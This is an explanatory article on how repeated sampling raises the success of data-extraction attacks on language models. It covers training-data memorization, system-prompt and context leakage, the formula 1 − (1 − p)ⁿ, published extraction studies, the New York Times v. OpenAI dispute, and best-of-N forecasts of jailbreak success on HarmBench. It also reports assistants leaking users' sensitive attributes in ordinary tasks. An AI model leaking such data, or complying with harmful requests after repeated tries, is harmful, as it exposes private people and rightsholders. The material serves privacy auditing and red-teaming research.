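# Repeated attempts in data-extraction attacks on language models

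## What an extraction attack is and why a second attempt can succeed

A data-extraction attack tries to make a language model output information that its developer, operator or user wanted to keep private. The attacker usually sends the model requests and reads the answers. Many requests fail because the model refuses or makes something up. But sending the same request again can produce a different answer, which sometimes contains the private information, so one failed request is only weak evidence that the information is safe.

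The target of an extraction attack is the specific secret the attacker wants. It may be a passage of training text that the model has memorized, a system prompt, or private data in the model's context.

Developers train language models on enormous collections of documents, and a model can store parts of them and reproduce them word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Those details were already on the web as contact information for a software project, but the person had not offered them for any other use. Extracting a novel harms its rightsholder. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly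 word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A system prompt is the instructions a company places before every user's message to shape how its product behaves. A firm that sells a tutoring assistant built on someone else's model may own little of value besides that text, so a leak hurts the firm. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, 2023) point out that anyone who has the prompt can essentially replicate the product, and that people buy and sell prompts on marketplaces.

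The context is all the text a model is given when it answers, including documents and notes from earlier conversations. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a personal assistant's context can include calendars, passwords, health records and bank details. The assistant can harm the user without any attacker, for example by mentioning a diagnosis in a message to the user's landlord. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured such leaks using invented users and ordinary tasks such as applying for a loan. Across 40 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 revealed 9.6% of the sensitive attributes somewhere they did not belong when it answered each task once, and 25.1% when it answered each task five times. Identical requests leaked different attributes on different runs.

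### What the attacker can see

Most outsiders reach a commercial model through a chat window or an API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, and get back only text. Fairoze and colleagues specify that the attacker sees no probabilities, no logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities) and nothing of the model's internal state. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of system-prompt extraction from leading models, makes the same assumption and adds that rate limits and cost restrict the number of requests.

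Some older papers use "black-box" for attackers who see more than the model's text. In *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the black-box attacker sees the model's output probabilities. This is a large advantage, because the attacker can notice that a particular card number is suspiciously likely even if the model never prints it. A text-only attacker can find out what is likely only by drawing answers, so the number of draws matters far more.

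### How the same request draws different answers

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one to add. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same request produces the same answer every time. Any given continuation therefore has a probability of exactly 1 or exactly 0 (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*). Sampling instead picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.

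For example, suppose a model has memorized the PIN 7391, and treat each digit as one token. As long as the preceding digits are correct, the model gives the four correct digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.9, and 0.9. At the second position, the remaining 0.6 all goes to one wrong digit, say 8. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it writes 7, then 8, and misses the PIN on every attempt. Sampling produces the full PIN with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2916, or about 29% of the time. Two independent samples have about a 50% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.7084²).

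The greedy answer is itself unlikely. After the wrong 8, the model has no memorized digits to follow. If it then spreads its probability about evenly over all ten digits, any particular PIN that starts with 78 has a probability of about 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%, about 54 times less than the true PIN. Greedy decoding picks the most probable digit at each step, which need not produce the most probable sequence.

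Operators can adjust how random the sampling is. The usual control is temperature, a number T by which the model's raw scores are divided before they become probabilities. This has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Low temperatures favour the leading token even more, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. High temperatures flatten the differences. For the toy PIN, assuming that each correct digit has a single wrong rival, the arithmetic comes out like this:

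| Temperature | Correct second digit | Each of the other digits | Whole PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (T → 0) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 16.5% | 99.98% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 98.8% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 75% | 19.0% |

More randomness helps at the one position where a wrong digit is most likely and hurts at the three where the correct digit is most likely, so the attacker does best with an intermediate amount.

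Top-k sampling, another common control, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities and samples from them. It is the same as greedy decoding when k = 1. Raising k to 2 keeps the correct second digit of the toy PIN, which restores the 29% chance.

Sampling can extract a passage from a real model even when greedy decoding fails. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so it chose a different token and left the passage. It would have completed the passage if it had chosen that token correctly, because every later token ranked first. Top-k sampling, with k = 40 and a temperature of 1, had a 16.2% chance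 of producing all 50 tokens on each attempt.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in the training data of a small model. After training, the model gave that number a higher probability than any other of the billion nine-digit numbers, about 15 times that of the runner-up. Greedy decoding would still have missed it, because the most likely first digit was 0. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which also plants secrets, measures recovery separately from rank, since the top-ranked code may never appear under greedy decoding.

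Refusals come from the same token-by-token process, so a model that usually declines a request may sometimes begin a response that complies. Ahmed and colleagues explain that in one attack of this type, most answers can respect the safeguards while the chance that at least one violates them keeps rising with the number of tries.

More attempts do not guarantee that an attacker will extract a secret, because the chance per attempt can be far too small. In tests of whole books on the open model Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage could count as memorized at generation probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷. Nobody will ever sample a passage that unlikely, and Cooper and colleagues would reserve the word "extractable" for text that is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of requests. Direct requests for a secret in the context can also fail. Fairoze and colleagues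 made 160 of them across eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded. However, if each request had the same independent chance of success, 160 failures would still be compatible with a chance of nearly 2% per request.

### What counts as an attempt

An attempt is one request meant to extract the target, together with the model's answer. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the chance that a single attempt yields the target. In the toy case, p is 0.29 with ordinary sampling and 0 with greedy decoding. The simplest setting is the one Zhang and colleagues assume for system prompts, where an attacker can make roughly 100 requests and the service resets between them, so no answer affects the next. The attacker may repeat one wording or vary it, and wording can matter a great deal. GPT-2 produced 25 digits of pi from one opening and 799 from a slightly longer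 one.

Two other activities also involve many requests, and it is easy to mistake them for repeated attempts.

In one kind of attack, trawling, the attacker sends a great many requests and keeps whatever memorized text comes up. Carlini and colleagues state that their GPT-2 study extracted data indiscriminately rather than targeting chosen pieces. Success in a trawl is the number of different records found, which is a poor guide to how hard any one of them was to extract. The share of output that is memorized can also mislead. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) note in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that this share would be very high for a model that repeated one memorized passage thousands of times, even though it revealed almost nothing. They therefore counted unique passages. A person who wants to know whether their own phone number is at risk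 needs p for that number, which can't be determined from the total number of records extracted.

The other is a long conversation that builds towards an answer. Each message relies on what the model has already written, so the messages are not independent draws.

The book experiments by Ahmed and colleagues had two phases, repeated attempts followed by a long conversation. The researchers first asked each model to continue a short opening passage, and counted a try as successful if the answer matched enough of the real next words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied straight away. For the Harry Potter book, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 258 tries with varied wordings and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took 5,179. Once a model had complied, the researchers repeatedly asked it to carry on from where it had stopped. This second phase was a single long run, and it could end abruptly. GPT-4.1 refused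 to continue after the first chapter, so the researchers recovered only 4% of the book. Counting the requests from both phases as "attempts" would give a number with no clear meaning, because only those in the first phase were repeated attempts at one target.

### Early work

Research on these attacks began with *The Secret Sharer* (2019), in which Carlini and colleagues added a sentence containing a social security number to a small model's training text and showed that the model would complete the number from its first few digits. They also trained models on the emails of Enron employees and recovered two credit card numbers and a social security number that the emails already contained. The first large extraction from a general-purpose model was the GPT-2 study published in 2021. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples, picked out 1,800 that looked suspicious, and confirmed that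 604 were memorized training text. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT, which had seemed to reveal almost none, for about $200 in query fees. They estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as many.

Most studies of memorized text in these years tried to extract each target only once. The standard test, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, prompts the model with the start of a training passage, generates one answer by greedy decoding, and records whether it reproduces the rest. This takes little compute, and a second greedy answer would only repeat the first. Some researchers also thought random sampling was unsuitable because it favours novel text over faithful copying. Hayes and colleagues object that real users sample and ask more than once. Someone looking for a credit card number can often check candidates elsewhere, so finding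 it on the sixth try is as useful to them as finding it on the first.

The GPT-2 study contains an early exception. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the opening shared by a set of web addresses, all from a single training document, and sampled 10,000 continuations. Among the addresses they report, the largest version of GPT-2 produced every one that occurred at least 33 times in that document. A single greedy answer could have produced only one of them.

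## From the chance of one attempt to the chance of many

The chance that an attacker eventually gets a secret depends on the per-attempt success rate, p, and on the number of attempts, n. To combine the two, it is easiest to start with failure. Suppose every attempt at a target succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the attacker has the target at least once, so the cumulative success rate is

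1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the toy PIN, where p is about 0.29, this gives 82% after five attempts and 97% after ten. Adding the five chances would give 146%, because addition counts a run with two successes twice. Addition is nearly accurate when successes are rare. For ten attempts at 1% each, the true chance is 9.6%, and addition gives 10%.

Someone planning an attack or a defence usually wants to know how many attempts it takes to reach a chosen cumulative rate, q. Setting 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ equal to q, rearranging and taking logarithms gives

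n = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. Any base of logarithm works.

| Per-attempt rate p | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance after 1/p attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 65.1% |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 63.2% |

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, dividing p by ten multiplies n, the number of attempts needed, by about ten. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so n is roughly a constant divided by p. The constant is about 0.69 for an even chance of at least one success and 3 for a 95% chance. The rule is less accurate when p is large. For example, an even chance takes one attempt when p is 50% and 14, rather than ten, when p is 5%.

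As the last column shows, a target that comes out once in a hundred attempts on average is not certain to come out within a hundred attempts, though this is a common assumption. A hundred attempts is the average wait for the first success, and the chance of succeeding within that wait is about 63%. The chance of failing 1/p times in a row is (1 − p)^(1/p), which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as p shrinks. A few very long waits pull the average up. At p = 1%, half of all attackers succeed within 69 attempts, while one in twenty still has nothing after 299.

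Past failures do not raise the chance that the next attempt will succeed. An attacker who knows that p is 1% and has failed a hundred times still needs 69 more attempts for an even chance of success. Real attackers rarely know p, though, and a long run of failures is a reason to think it is low.

The formula requires p to stay the same and the attempts to be independent. Repeating one request to a model that samples its answers and remembers nothing between requests meets both conditions. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by having the open model Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations of each, and the results matched its predictions. The formula applies to one target at a time, and it gives wrong answers if p is the average rate across many different targets.

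### When more attempts cannot help

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every n, so more attempts don't help. Top-k sampling makes this common. If any token in the target is not among the k most probable at its position, the whole target has a probability of zero. When Hayes and colleagues sampled from Pythia 2.8B's top 40 tokens, roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 email passages they tested had a probability of exactly zero.

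That zero holds only for one sampling rule and one opening text. A passage that is impossible under top-k sampling still has some chance under plain sampling, which can choose any token, although that chance may be too small to be useful in practice. At a probability of 10⁻²⁷ per attempt, an even chance of producing the passage at least once takes about 7 × 10²⁶ attempts. A different opening text can also change the probabilities completely.

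### (n, p)-discoverable extraction

Hayes and colleagues used the formula to measure memorization. As in the standard greedy test, the model gets the opening of a training passage. The passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts would produce the rest of the passage exactly at least once with probability p or more.

The p in this name is the threshold that the researcher chooses for the cumulative rate. It corresponds to q in the formula above, not to the per-attempt rate. The Pythia 12B passage that greedy decoding misses has a per-attempt rate of 16.2% under top-k sampling. At that fixed rate, it takes 4 attempts to meet a threshold of 50%, 17 to meet 95% and 27 to meet 99%. The older greedy test is the special case in which n and the threshold both equal 1.

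Estimating per-attempt rates by repeated sampling would take thousands of generations per passage and would still miss very low rates. Hayes and colleagues can calculate the rate directly because they already know the passage. They feed it to the model, which computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. They then apply the sampling rule, for instance by keeping the 40 most probable tokens and rescaling, and read off the probability of the passage's actual next token. Multiplying these probabilities across the remainder gives the per-attempt rate. (In practice they add logarithms, since the products get very small.) The calculation takes about as much compute as one greedy test, and the same probabilities also give the rate for other ways of splitting the passage.

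The method suits a developer auditing its own model or a researcher working with an open model. An attacker who sees only the model's text output can't use it, because they don't have the probabilities or the passage it requires.

The probability of generating a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a slightly lower probability per token makes a long passage much harder to extract. A rate of 16.2% over 50 tokens means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 96% at a typical position. If that were 90%, the rate for the whole passage would fall to 0.5%, and a 50% chance of extracting it at least once would take 135 attempts. At 80%, it would take about 48,600 attempts.

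The shortcut works only for exact copies. To allow for one wrong token, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all the near-copies, about 1.6 million for a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Hayes and colleagues suggest generating samples and counting the close matches instead.

### What the Enron emails showed

The main experiments used 10,000 of the Enron emails in the Pile, a public text collection on which the research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models. For each email, the model received 50 tokens and had to produce the next 50. Pythia dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, so the percentages are useful for testing the method but are a poor guide to what today's commercial models leak.

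| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Maximum with top-k sampling (k = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

For the smaller model, the maximum is seven times the greedy figure, but it includes many emails that few attackers would ever extract. With enough attempts, any passage whose per-attempt rate is above zero will pass any threshold short of certainty. The maximum is therefore the share of emails whose tokens all fall within the top 40, which fits the finding that roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 had no chance of being extracted. With 500,000 attempts per email and a threshold of 90%, Hayes and colleagues report that 4.4% of emails pass for Pythia 2.8B. So more than half of the emails that make up the 9.04% maximum have a per-attempt rate below about one in 217,000.

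The greedy figure is too high for someone who samples only a few times. Suppose the correct token ranks first at all 50 positions, with a probability of 94% each time. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but sampling does so only 4.5% of the time, so someone who samples two or three times will probably not see it. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling catches up with the greedy figure only after about 17 attempts if the threshold is 50%, and after about 169 if it is 99.9%. Both numbers follow from the fact that about 1.3% of the emails have a per-attempt rate of 4% or more. At 4%, 17 attempts give an even chance and 169 give near certainty. Hayes and colleagues conclude that published greedy figures may overstate what ordinary users encounter, even though they understate what a persistent attacker could get.

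Greedy tests can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling at every number of attempts, for the same threshold. Hayes and colleagues add that greedy decoding underestimates the risk more for larger models. The gap between the sampling and greedy rates does grow, from 7.7 percentage points for Pythia 2.8B to 13 for Pythia 12B, but the ratio between them falls from about seven to about five.

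The results also depend on the sampling rule. When Hayes and colleagues restricted Pythia 2.8B to its top two tokens, a single attempt extracted about 1.5% of the emails at a threshold of 10%, more than with k = 40. With more attempts, k = 40 extracted more. As with the toy PIN, a larger k lowers the rate for text to which the model assigns high probability, but gives some chance to text that a smaller k excludes.

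The exact percentages may depend on which emails are tested. In *PrivacyGuard*, an open-source tool for privacy audits, Melis, Grange and colleagues at Meta (2025) repeated the measurement on Pythia 12B with their own selection of 10,000 Enron emails. Greedy decoding reproduced 4.5% of the passages, compared with 3.07% in the original. They warn that the results are sensitive to how the emails are filtered and sampled, which the original paper does not fully describe. They also report that 6.8% of the passages had a per-attempt extraction rate above 1%, and 1.4% had a rate above 50%. By the formula, 299 attempts at any passage in the 6.8% would give an attacker at least a 95% chance of extracting it.

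### Other models and other ways of generating text

Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, independently reached similar conclusions using Meta's Llama and OPT models. They computed the probability of generating each passage in one attempt and counted the passage as leaked after X attempts if that probability was above 1/X. By the 63% rule, such a passage has at least about a 63% chance of appearing in X attempts. Random sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts, depending on the data and the sampling rule, and after 20 or fewer in all but one case. The usual single-attempt measure understated the leakage from 30 attempts per passage by a factor of up to 2.14.

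A further experiment tested whether near-copies are easier to extract than exact ones. The targets were names of people, places and organisations, each four tokens long. Under top-k sampling with k = 5, allowing one or two wrong tokens made no difference to the chance of extraction for 85% to 95% of the names. Once the model has written a wrong token, it must continue from that mistake, and it usually stops following the target. Allowing errors helped more often under plain sampling, where allowing one wrong token made at least 36% of the names in one dataset and 52% in the other easier to extract.

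Diffusion language models need a small change to the calculation. A conventional model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills in some of them at each step, in an order that can vary from run to run. The chance of reproducing a passage depends on that order, so Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, average the chance over many random orders. This average is the right p for the formula because each attempt draws a new order. On 200 test passages, the average agreed closely with the success rate over 100,000 generations.

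They then trained several models further on the Enron emails and gave each one 3,000 openings that led up to an email address. The table shows how many addresses each model would yield within 10,000 attempts.

| Model | At a 50% threshold | At a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 1.1B parameters | 213 | 139 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B, all blanks filled at once | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B, one blank per step | 16 | 7 |
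| LLaDA-8B (diffusion), all blanks filled at once | 9 | 8 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion), one blank per step | 179 | 122 |

The two 1.1B models can be compared fairly because they had the same training data and setup, and the diffusion model leaked far less than the conventional one. LLaDA-8B leaked nearly as much as the small conventional model, but it was trained on about 150 times as much text. Filling one blank at a time increases leakage because each correct token helps the model guess the next, whereas guesses made all at once cannot draw on each other. Luo and colleagues prove that finer steps cannot reduce exact recall if the order is fixed and extra correct context never makes the predictions worse. They also found that most of the addresses that were practical to extract appeared after a modest number of attempts, and further attempts added fewer and fewer.

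### How many attempts should count as a leak

Hayes and colleagues decline to fix n or the threshold because the right choice depends on the information being extracted. A developer might accept a model that easily reproduces a stock phrase but refuse to release one that outputs a phone number once in a thousand attempts.

They suggest choosing by estimating how many requests an attacker could afford and making sure that extracting the target would take more than that, perhaps by limiting the number of requests. The formula then gives the highest per-attempt extraction rate, p, that the developer can tolerate. If an attacker can make 100 attempts and the developer accepts a 1% risk of a leak, p must be no higher than about 0.01%. For 10,000 attempts, the limit is about one in a million. A greedy test can't show whether a model stays below these limits, because it records only whether the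 passage came out.

The choice of n also depends on whose attempts count. A person whose phone number leaks is harmed whichever attacker gets it. If a thousand people each make 100 attempts, with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt, each person has only about a 1% chance of succeeding, but at least one of them almost certainly will. Very large values of n create a different problem, because a model may eventually produce the right text by accident.

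### The dispute in New York Times v. OpenAI

The same question has come up in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Its evidence included Exhibit J, a set of outputs that closely matched Times articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get them, as Insurance Journal reported in *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI also accused the Times of paying someone to "hack" its products by exploiting a bug with deceptive prompts. The Times denied this and said it had simply given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

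Both accounts of the prompting could be true, since an attacker can repeat a simple request thousands of times. The total number of attempts is also not enough to calculate the success rate per attempt. In a hypothetical case with 30,000 attempts, 300 on each of 100 articles, one success per article would suggest a rate of around 0.3%. If all 30,000 attempts targeted a single article and produced it once, the rate would be a hundred times lower. Calculating the real rate would require the full record of prompts and answers, including the failures. In March 2026, OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

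By September 2026, when OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule in its favour without a trial, the argument had moved on to much larger tests. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim copies of text from the publishers' articles, or 0.00012%. OpenAI also says that the publishers' own experts found even lower rates in user chats, and that the longest copies ran to 29 and 43 words.

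These figures are relevant to how often ordinary users receive copied articles, which matters if the court is asking whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers. They are not success rates per attempt, because most of those 20 million conversations were presumably not attempts to extract an article. Someone trying to extract one could have a far better chance than 0.00012%.

OpenAI's expert also ran direct tests. In the first, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced over 68,000 answers, none of which contained copied text. This is strong evidence that the average rate of copying for such prompts is very low, but weaker evidence about any single article, which would have had about 96 answers if the expert spread them evenly. With that many attempts, an article with a 3% chance of being copied in each would still have about a 5% chance of never being copied. In a second test, the expert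 used over 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles, or roughly 500 each, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. That average could come from scattered phrases in all 19 articles, or from more than 40% of one article and nothing from the rest.

By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some of them on models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot reach, and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works, with under 4.4% of the text of each on average. OpenAI presents this as proof that copying is rare even under extreme effort, but a small percentage of the works can still be a large number. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert 10.8 million works, and 1% of that would be 108,000. Spread over all of them, 250 million prompts would come to only about 23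 per work.

The publishers dispute the conversation sample. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had destroyed millions of chat histories and hidden its ability to search its data for their articles, as Crane-Newman reported in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and that it asked the judge in August to reject them. The period that a sample covers also matters, because OpenAI at some point added a filter to block copied text, and a low rate with the filter would not show that the rate was low without it. In March a magistrate judge had ordered the company to hand over 88 million outputs from before the filter, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New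 York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers also cite OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He wrote that language models are "particularly good at predicting text of news articles", according to a filing covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence*. His statement supports the claim that the models learned a good deal from news text, but it does not give an extraction rate for any article.

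The court has not said how many attempts would be too many, and it may never need to. The main issue before Stein is whether training on the articles was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. On 6 November 2026, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. He had not ruled as of mid-November.

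## Why an average success rate misleads

Suppose a model has memorized 100 secrets. Ten of them each leak in 10% of attempts, and the other ninety never leak. The average success rate per attempt is 1%. If every secret had that rate, the formula for a single target would give each one a 63% chance of leaking within 100 attempts, so someone who knew only the average would expect about 63 leaks. The true number is ten, because each of the ten weak secrets is almost certain to leak within 100 attempts and the others cannot. With 1,000 attempts per secret, the same calculation gives nearly 100 leaks, but still only the ten weak secrets leak.

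An average success rate of 1% correctly gives about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. But those successes all come from the ten weak secrets, roughly ten each, and the attacker learns nothing new after the first success on each secret. If every secret had a 1% success rate, the 100 successes would cover about 63 different secrets.

Whenever success rates differ between targets and n is more than 1, the average rate overstates how many targets leak. At 100 attempts, raising a target's rate from 0 to 1% adds 63 percentage points to its chance of leaking, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds almost nothing, because that target was already almost certain to leak. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is concave, meaning it flattens as p grows, so the average of the targets' chances of leaking is lower than the chance calculated from their average rate. The error is small when n × p is well below 1 for every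 target, because the formula is then close to n × p. In the example, ten attempts per secret give 6.5 expected leaks, compared with 9.6 predicted from the average rate.

Even when the average rate overestimates the overall risk, it underestimates the risk to the ten weak secrets. Their owner would see a rate of 1% and expect an attacker to need 69 attempts for an even chance of success, when seven are enough.

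GPT-5's leaks in the *CIMemories* tests show the same pattern. If every attribute had been equally likely to leak, the share exposed would have grown from 9.6% after one round to about 40% after five. It actually grew to 25.1%, so some attributes must have leaked repeatedly while others did not leak.

### Exponential for each target, a power law for the average

Rates in practice rarely fall into two neat groups. They spread over a wide range, and the share of targets that have leaked can then keep creeping upwards for a very long time. Two studies from 2024 found this in other settings. Brown and colleagues gave models many tries at mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues made many tries at getting models to comply with harmful requests. In both, the average failure rate fell roughly as a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in attempts multiplied it by about the same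 factor. (They measured minus the logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate once most targets have given way.)

For a single target, though, the probability that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. Each extra attempt multiplies it by the same factor, and a tenfold increase in attempts raises it to the tenth power. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined individual targets in the data from both studies. The data covered Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of requests that a model should refuse. The probability of failure fell exponentially on each problem and each request, as the formula predicts, and followed a power law only when averaged across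 them.

Targets with per-attempt success rates close to zero make the average failure rate fall slowly as attempts accumulate. After n attempts, a target whose success rate is well above 1/n has probably leaked, and one whose rate is well below 1/n probably hasn't. The share still unleaked is therefore roughly the share of targets with rates below 1/n. If that share shrinks slowly as n grows, so does the average failure rate, even though each target's own failure rate falls exponentially.

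In words, the condition is that near zero the density of targets, meaning how thickly they cluster around a given rate, behaves like a power of that rate. In symbols, for small p the density must be close to

C · p^(b − 1)

where C and b are positive constants. For large n, the share of targets still unleaked is then about

C · Γ(b) · n^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The second line follows from the first because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and averaging e^(−np) over that density gives exactly this expression. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse as well, under mild assumptions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have this form.

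The exponent b controls how fast the unleaked share falls as attempts increase. When b is 1, the targets' chances of leaking per attempt are spread evenly near zero, and ten times as many attempts cut the unleaked share to a tenth. The same increase cuts it only to 40% when b is 0.4, because more of the targets have chances very close to zero.

Llama 3 8B was an exception to the pattern, but it supports the explanation. All 159 requests succeeded against it within the number of attempts that Hughes and colleagues allowed. It had no cluster of requests with success rates near zero, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The opposite exception, which matters more for secrets, occurs when some targets have a success rate of exactly zero, as the ninety secrets do in the first example. The average failure rate then levels off at those targets' share of the total.

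### A worked example with the Beta distribution

The usual model for the spread of success rates is the Beta distribution, whose density at rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1). A small α puts many targets near zero, and a large β makes high rates rare. The average rate is α / (α + β). When p is near zero, (1 − p)^(β − 1) is almost 1, so the density has the form that Schaeffer and colleagues require, with b equal to α.

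*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses α = 0.4 and β = 4 in one simulation. These values are illustrative and don't describe any particular model. With them, the average success rate is 9.1%, but half of the targets have rates below about 4%, and 12% have rates below 0.1%.

| Attempts per target | Leaked if rates vary this way | Leaked if every target has the average rate |
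|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

The two columns have the same average success rate on a single attempt. Extracting 95% of the targets takes 32 attempts per target with the uniform rate, but about 6,600 with the varied rates.

The slowdown comes from selection. The first attempts extract the weak targets, so those that remain are harder on average. With these values, the average success rate is 2.8% among targets that have survived ten attempts, 0.38% among those that have survived 100, and 0.04% among those that have survived 1,000. An attacker who works through a long list will see the yield fall even though no target has become safer, and could easily mistake this for a defence that has started to respond.

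### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing every target 1,000 times is expensive, so a forecast from a smaller test would be useful. Feng and colleagues built one, called SABER, on the Beta distribution. The tester makes n attempts at each target, counts the successes for each, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The forecast for a larger number of attempts, N, is

leaked after N = 1 − (1 − leaked after n) × (n / N)^α

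In the Beta example above, 73.6% of targets have leaked after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Multiplying the unleaked 26.4% by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, gives 10.5% still unleaked at 1,000 attempts. The forecast is therefore that 89.5% will have leaked, compared with the exact figure of 89.4%.

In the formula, a larger α means faster growth. In one passage, however, Feng and colleagues describe a small α as a sign that risk rises rapidly, a claim their equations don't support.

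SABER was tested on the same 159 HarmBench requests, in all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automatic judges of whether the model had complied. Based on 100 attempts per request, its forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve errors in the results table.) SABER's largest error was about six points, when it forecast 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%.

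The baseline avoids averaging across requests by putting each request's observed rate into the single-target formula. Its predictions were still too low in eleven of the twelve combinations, and in the twelfth every request had already succeeded. The error comes from requests with no successes in the small test. A request with a true rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. If that happens, the baseline assigns it a rate of zero and predicts that it will never succeed, though it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

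Using the average success rate across targets forecasts too many successes, while estimating each target's rate separately from a short test forecasts too few. Fitting a distribution to the rates helps because it allows for rates too low for the short test to detect. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same idea in their forecasting method, which estimated the power-law exponent on synthetic data with about a tenth of the error of an ordinary line fit.

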